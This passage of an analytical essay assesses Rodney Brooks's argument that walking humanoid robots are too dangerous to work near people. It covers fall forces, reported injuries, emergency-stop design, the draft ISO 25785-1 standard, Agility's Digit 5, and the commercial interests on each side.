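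The joules in the table cannot predict an injury by themselves, because the same energy can produce very different forces. Wang and colleagues also dropped a 5-kilogram weight from one metre, which releases 49 joules. The peak force was 86.8 kilonewtons on a bare surface and 11.2 kilonewtons on a 12-millimetre pad. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, likewise gives a safe speed that depends on the stiffness of the body part as well as on the masses.

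These results support Brooks's view that a falling humanoid hits very hard, but they also show that padding helps a lot. Some of the researchers work for EngineAI, which makes the PM01. The paper cites Brooks's essay when it describes the dangers of falls, so that part is not independent support for him. The researchers never dropped the robot on a crash-test dummy, the obvious way to find out what it does to a person.

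### People hurt so far

The injury closest to Brooks's description happened in China in February 2026. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a G1 that lost its balance in front of a crowd, hit the ground and thrashed its limbs. It bloodied the nose of a man, apparently its operator, who had tried to catch it.

Eren Chen, who says he works for another robot company, Booster Robotics, blamed training that makes the robot do whatever it takes to stand up again. If Chen is right, the motors were adding energy after the fall, and cutting the power would have helped. The robot was one of the small models that Brooks had called "safe-ish". In his January review, Brooks criticized humanoids for being unable to get up without human help, but Wang and colleagues' padded robot fell and got up more than thirty times in a row.

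Other injuries had little to do with balance:

- In Chengdu, a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator and injured them, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026).
- In a shopping mall in Shaanxi, a dancing robot failed to detect a child and struck the child's face with its arm, as OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) records.
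- In Xinjiang, a G1 in a clown wig spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach during a show. Prada reports that he was not seriously injured.

Staying three metres away would probably have prevented all of these injuries. They support the distance Brooks keeps, but not his reason for it, because at least two of the robots were carrying out a routine with people too close.

Humanoid makers told the *Wall Street Journal* that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed anyone. This is evidence that humanoids are not already injuring people on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if full-size ones worked among people, because some still work behind barriers. Agility's robots at one car-parts factory, for example, are inside a Plexiglas cage.

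*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 events from research papers, demonstration reports and online videos. The most common were falls onto a person (18 cases), followed by blows from an arm or torso (15). Contact with a swinging leg, the danger Brooks stresses most, accounted for 10. Wen did not count the hours in which nothing went wrong, so the figures are not injury rates. In the videos of falls, about 1.2 seconds passed between the first slip of a foot and the loss of balance, leaving a bystander very little time to move.

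### Teaching robots to fall

Engineers can try to make a humanoid's falls less violent. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned controller for the G1 that takes over when a fall is unavoidable. Over more than 5,000 falls, it reduced the peak force between the robot and the ground by 68.3 per cent, compared with a controller that kept trying to walk.

The purpose was to protect the robot. In some falls it turns and stretches out an arm to shield its head and hands, which could hurt someone standing beside it. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same aim, because a metal body doesn't absorb impact well or heal. A gentler landing might also do less harm to a person underneath, but neither project was designed to test that.

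Steering the fall looks more promising for protecting bystanders. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) mentions earlier methods that direct a falling robot so that a safer part of it makes contact. Engineers could perhaps adapt these methods to make the robot fall away from people, but the robot would have to know where everyone was and choose a direction in about a second, and in a crowded room there may be no safe direction.

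A robot can also lower itself before it loses its balance. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility's Digit 5, which moves away, stops or sits down when it detects people nearby. Sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass, so it has less far to fall. Sitting down helps only if the robot detects the person early enough to do it.

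## Whether walking humanoids can be cleared to work among people (2025–2026)

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicted that walking humanoids would stay too dangerous to be close to people unless engineers came up with "new types of mechanical systems". He first posted the prediction on 26 March 2025, and it runs to 1 January 2036. In his September essay, he added that no humanoid will "get certified to be deployed in zones that also have people in them" until somebody designs a much safer two-legged robot.

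Brooks uses "close" to mean within centimetres, since he has in mind people leaning on robots and robots helping them out of bed. If a robot that shared a factory floor with people but kept its distance were certified, the September claim would be wrong but the March prediction would still stand.

Refuting the March prediction would require humanoids with today's stiff legs and strong motors to work within arm's reach of people before 2036, for long enough to show that they rarely hurt anyone. Refuting the September claim would require an independent body to approve such a robot to walk where people also walk. A certificate for a robot in a workcell, or for a single part such as the emergency stop, would not count.

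Both claims leave Brooks room to say he was right even if a robot turns out to be safe. He has not said what makes a mechanical system "new", so he could count a safe robot's springs or padding as new. The September claim is looser still, because he could say that any robot that passed was the safer design he was waiting for. A fair test is where the safety comes from, and Brooks was wrong if sensors and software make much the same legs safe.

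### Why the stop button can bring a robot down

An emergency stop relies on the machine being safe without power, as a conveyor belt is. A standing humanoid is unsafe without power because its motors must constantly correct its balance. When the motors lose power, its knees fold. If the joints offered no resistance, hips 0.9 metres up could reach the floor in about half a second.

A braking circuit like Baxter's would not keep a robot on its feet, and in January 2026 Brooks knew of no equivalent for humanoids.

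Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company ran into this problem with Digit. The third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over if communication failed.

Agility then put a dedicated safety computer inside Digit and gave the robot a category 1 stop, which cuts the power only after the machine has come to rest, rather than at once as a category 0 stop does. Digit's motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

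The controlled stop can handle a pressed button or a lost radio link, but not a dead battery or a broken knee motor, because the legs must keep working for another second or so. Brooks made the same point to a reader, describing a walking robot as "something that can fall on you just through loss of power". Agility evidently did not think the new stop was enough either, since it kept every deployed Digit in a workcell.

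### A standard still in draft

Existing safety standards do not fully cover walking factory robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explained the gap in its proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that have to balance. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots but not their use in industry.

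ISO 25785-1 would cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 ISO had moved it to committee draft, the stage at which committee members review the text, but a wider vote and publication were still to come. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard. In October, Koetsier (2026) described the rules for humanoids working without fences as nowhere near ready in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*.

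The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Even if published, it would not cover the case Brooks cares about most, which is private homes, where many elderly people would need help. It also does not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A second part, on installing the robots in a particular workplace, has not been written yet.

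Makers do not have to wait for an agreed standard for walking robots, because ISO standards are voluntary and a certifier can assess a robot's safety functions against more general standards. But without one, it is harder to judge how much assurance a walking robot's certificate gives.

China has the same problem on a larger scale. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write these standards, some of them on safety, by 2028. The government also wants the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand and to have them in regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026. The robots would then be working well before the standards were complete.

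### How far away is a safe distance?

Standards for industrial robots already allow a machine to share space with people if it slows down and stops as they approach. Leaving out allowances for sensor error and for a person's reach, the gap it needs is:

gap = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

Standards usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose a humanoid walking at 1 metre per second takes 0.3 seconds to detect someone and another second to stop, travelling half a metre while stopping. In those 1.3 seconds, a person walking towards the robot covers about 2.1 metres and the robot covers 0.8 metres, so the gap between them needs to be about 2.9 metres.

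That is almost the distance Brooks recommends, but the numbers are invented, and others would give a different result. The formula also assumes that the robot stays upright when it stops. If it might fall towards the person, the gap must increase by roughly the robot's height, to 4.7 metres for a robot 1.8 metres tall.

So a certifier could approve a humanoid for a shared factory floor without anyone showing that it is safe to stand next to while it walks. Agility is inconsistent about whether it promises safety in a shared space or safety at close range. Its own account defines "cooperative safety" as working in the same space as people "at a safe distance". Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, defined the term as "the ability for the robot to work in close proximity with people", according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report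 carried by Claims Journal.

### What the makers say

The most direct reply to Brooks came in the comments under his essay, from somebody who appears to work for Agility. The commenter wrote that roboticists generally accept workcells, so in the short term humanoids are "nothing special" to regulators. They added that a 24-month roadmap to a robot that could leave the workcell in industry was still "a conservative timeline". Brooks replied that "all future timelines are conservative until they are not" and advised the commenter not to hold their breath.

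The commenter is right about workcells, but in making this point concedes most of Brooks's case, because factories use fences when they cannot make the robot itself safe enough. Brooks also asks why anyone would build a human-shaped machine for a space with no people in it.

Aaron Prather, who directs robotics work at the standards organisation ASTM International, takes a middle position. He told Fernholz, in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, that humanoids are not inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, especially once they leave places where people are trained to work with them. Brooks also thinks a safe walking robot is possible, but he expects it to be a different kind of machine, whereas Prather emphasises rules.

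Fernholz also reports a lawsuit against Figure, a humanoid company that has raised almost $2 billion since 2022. In November 2025 its former head of product safety sued for wrongful termination, claiming that Figure fired him after he tried to adopt stringent safety guidelines. Figure denied the allegations, said it had dismissed him for poor performance, and declined to discuss its technology. If he is right, the way Figure makes decisions is worrying, but so far there are only the two sides' conflicting accounts.

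### Digit 5 and the other robots of 2026

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, and Agility designed this one to work without them. Diez said that nobody could put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needed its own Plexiglas walls.

The robot stops or sits down when its sensors detect people, and it gives visible and audible signals before it moves. A separate safety controller inside the robot intervenes if someone comes too close. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a further layer from another company, FORT Robotics, which includes a hand-held stop control and a system that gives the robot information from beyond its own sensors. That system may be more useful than the stop control, because a supervisor with a button would have about a second to react if the robot stumbled.

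Almost all of this is sensing and software, which makes Digit 5 a good test of Brooks's view. The new legs bend like a person's instead of backwards and have new actuators, but Agility presents them as a way to lift more, not as a safety feature.

Digit 5 is also about twice as heavy as an earlier Digit. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese trade report, gives its weight as 129 kilograms and its height as 1.81 metres. If its centre of mass is at half its height, a fall releases about 1,150 joules, over 40 per cent more than a 91-kilogram humanoid of similar height. Agility has made its robot heavier and is relying on it to detect people in time, whereas Brooks thought that makers were moving to lighter robots because they had seen the danger.

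PLd, the grade that Sawyer's safety controls met, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the record could show only that the rate was below about one in 22,000 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. And because the robots were behind barriers, those hours don't test how well Digit 5 detects people.

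The fleets Agility hopes to sell make this more pressing. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reports a target of more than 20 hours' work a day. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would run for 3.65 million hours a year. At one dangerous failure per million hours, its safety controls would fail three or four times a year, though a failure can hurt someone only if they are close by.

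In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a speaker who seems to be from Agility says of cooperative safety that "we have solved it". That claim is premature, because neither Agility's account nor the launch reports name an independent body that has certified Digit 5 to walk among people, and customers do not have the robot yet. 凤凰网 puts early access in the first half of 2027 and general sales at the end of that year. If the commenter's 24 months began with Brooks's essay, they end in September 2027, before general sales, so whether Agility meets its timeline will depend on the early customers. Agility's orders, worth over $300 million, depend on the robot meeting its specifications.

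The evidence on other makers is thinner:

- **1X** offers a $20,000 home robot called NEO, with employees controlling it remotely for some tasks. A home robot has to share space with people. The company told Fernholz that new mechanisms make NEO "uniquely safe and compliant around people", but he mentions no certificate. If the claim is true, NEO would fit the exception in Brooks's prediction, since its safety would come from new mechanics.
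- **Boston Dynamics** is among the companies that, according to Koetsier, are taking orders for robots to work without fences within 18 months. That is a plan, and he names no certifier.

Homes will be harder than factories. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares AI training data, told Koetsier that homes have children, pets, clutter and changing light, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit sells help with this, but the comparison is reasonable. Demonstrations don't show the rare failures in which people get hurt.

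### Light robots and elderly people

A lighter robot does less damage when it falls, but Brooks objects that it is too weak to hold up an elderly person. Weak motors are only part of the difficulty. Suppose that someone puts their weight on a robot's hands, 35 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, and that its toes are 12 centimetres in front. The robot tips forward when:

load × (35 − 12) > robot's mass × 12

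It can therefore hold up about half its own mass, which is 17 kilograms for a 32-kilogram robot like the Unitree G1 and 47 kilograms for a 91-kilogram robot. Leaning back or putting a foot forward would help both robots, but the heavier one would still hold up more. Digit 5 would manage 67 kilograms by this measure, although Agility rates it to carry only 23. A heavier robot can steady a person better, but more weight could also fall on them.

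In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In the summer of 2026 he declared himself right 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had seen no demonstration that worked "again and again" for even one of these tasks, and thought such robots were much further away.

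This was a fairly safe prediction, since only an early arrival could have proved it wrong. Brooks took no pleasure in it. He had expected governments and other funders to pay for the basic research, and now fears that most people between 40 and 65 will have nobody to look after them at the end of their lives.

### Wheels, and what Brooks sells

Brooks expects successful humanoids to have wheels. A robot on a broad, heavy base with four wheels stays upright when somebody cuts the power, so an ordinary emergency stop button works. Bloomberg's report on Digit 5 also describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones.

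But wheels alone do not solve the problem. Brooks thinks humanoids will get two wheels at first and perhaps more later, and a robot balancing on two wheels can fall over without power, as a walking one can. The draft of ISO 25785-1 covers wheeled balancing robots for this reason. Wheels are also bad at stairs, and Brooks lists steps among the things that make real homes hard for robots. He told a reader that safety approval is "really hard" even for wheeled robots.

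Brooks has a commercial interest in persuading people that legged robots are dangerous, because his company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investors' money. He mentions the company in the essay, so readers can allow for that interest.

Brooks also has experience that most critics lack. Robust AI's robots work across North America without remote operators, and anyone nearby can grab one and steer it somewhere else. This is close to what his second law of robotics requires, and it is much easier to achieve with a cart than with a walking robot that might fall on the person who grabs it.

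Agility has the opposite interest, because it badly needs its robots out of their workcells. It had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, and it is going public in a deal that values it at $2.5 billion. Its account of Digits falling over when communication failed is therefore better evidence for Brooks's point about emergency stops than anything he has written.
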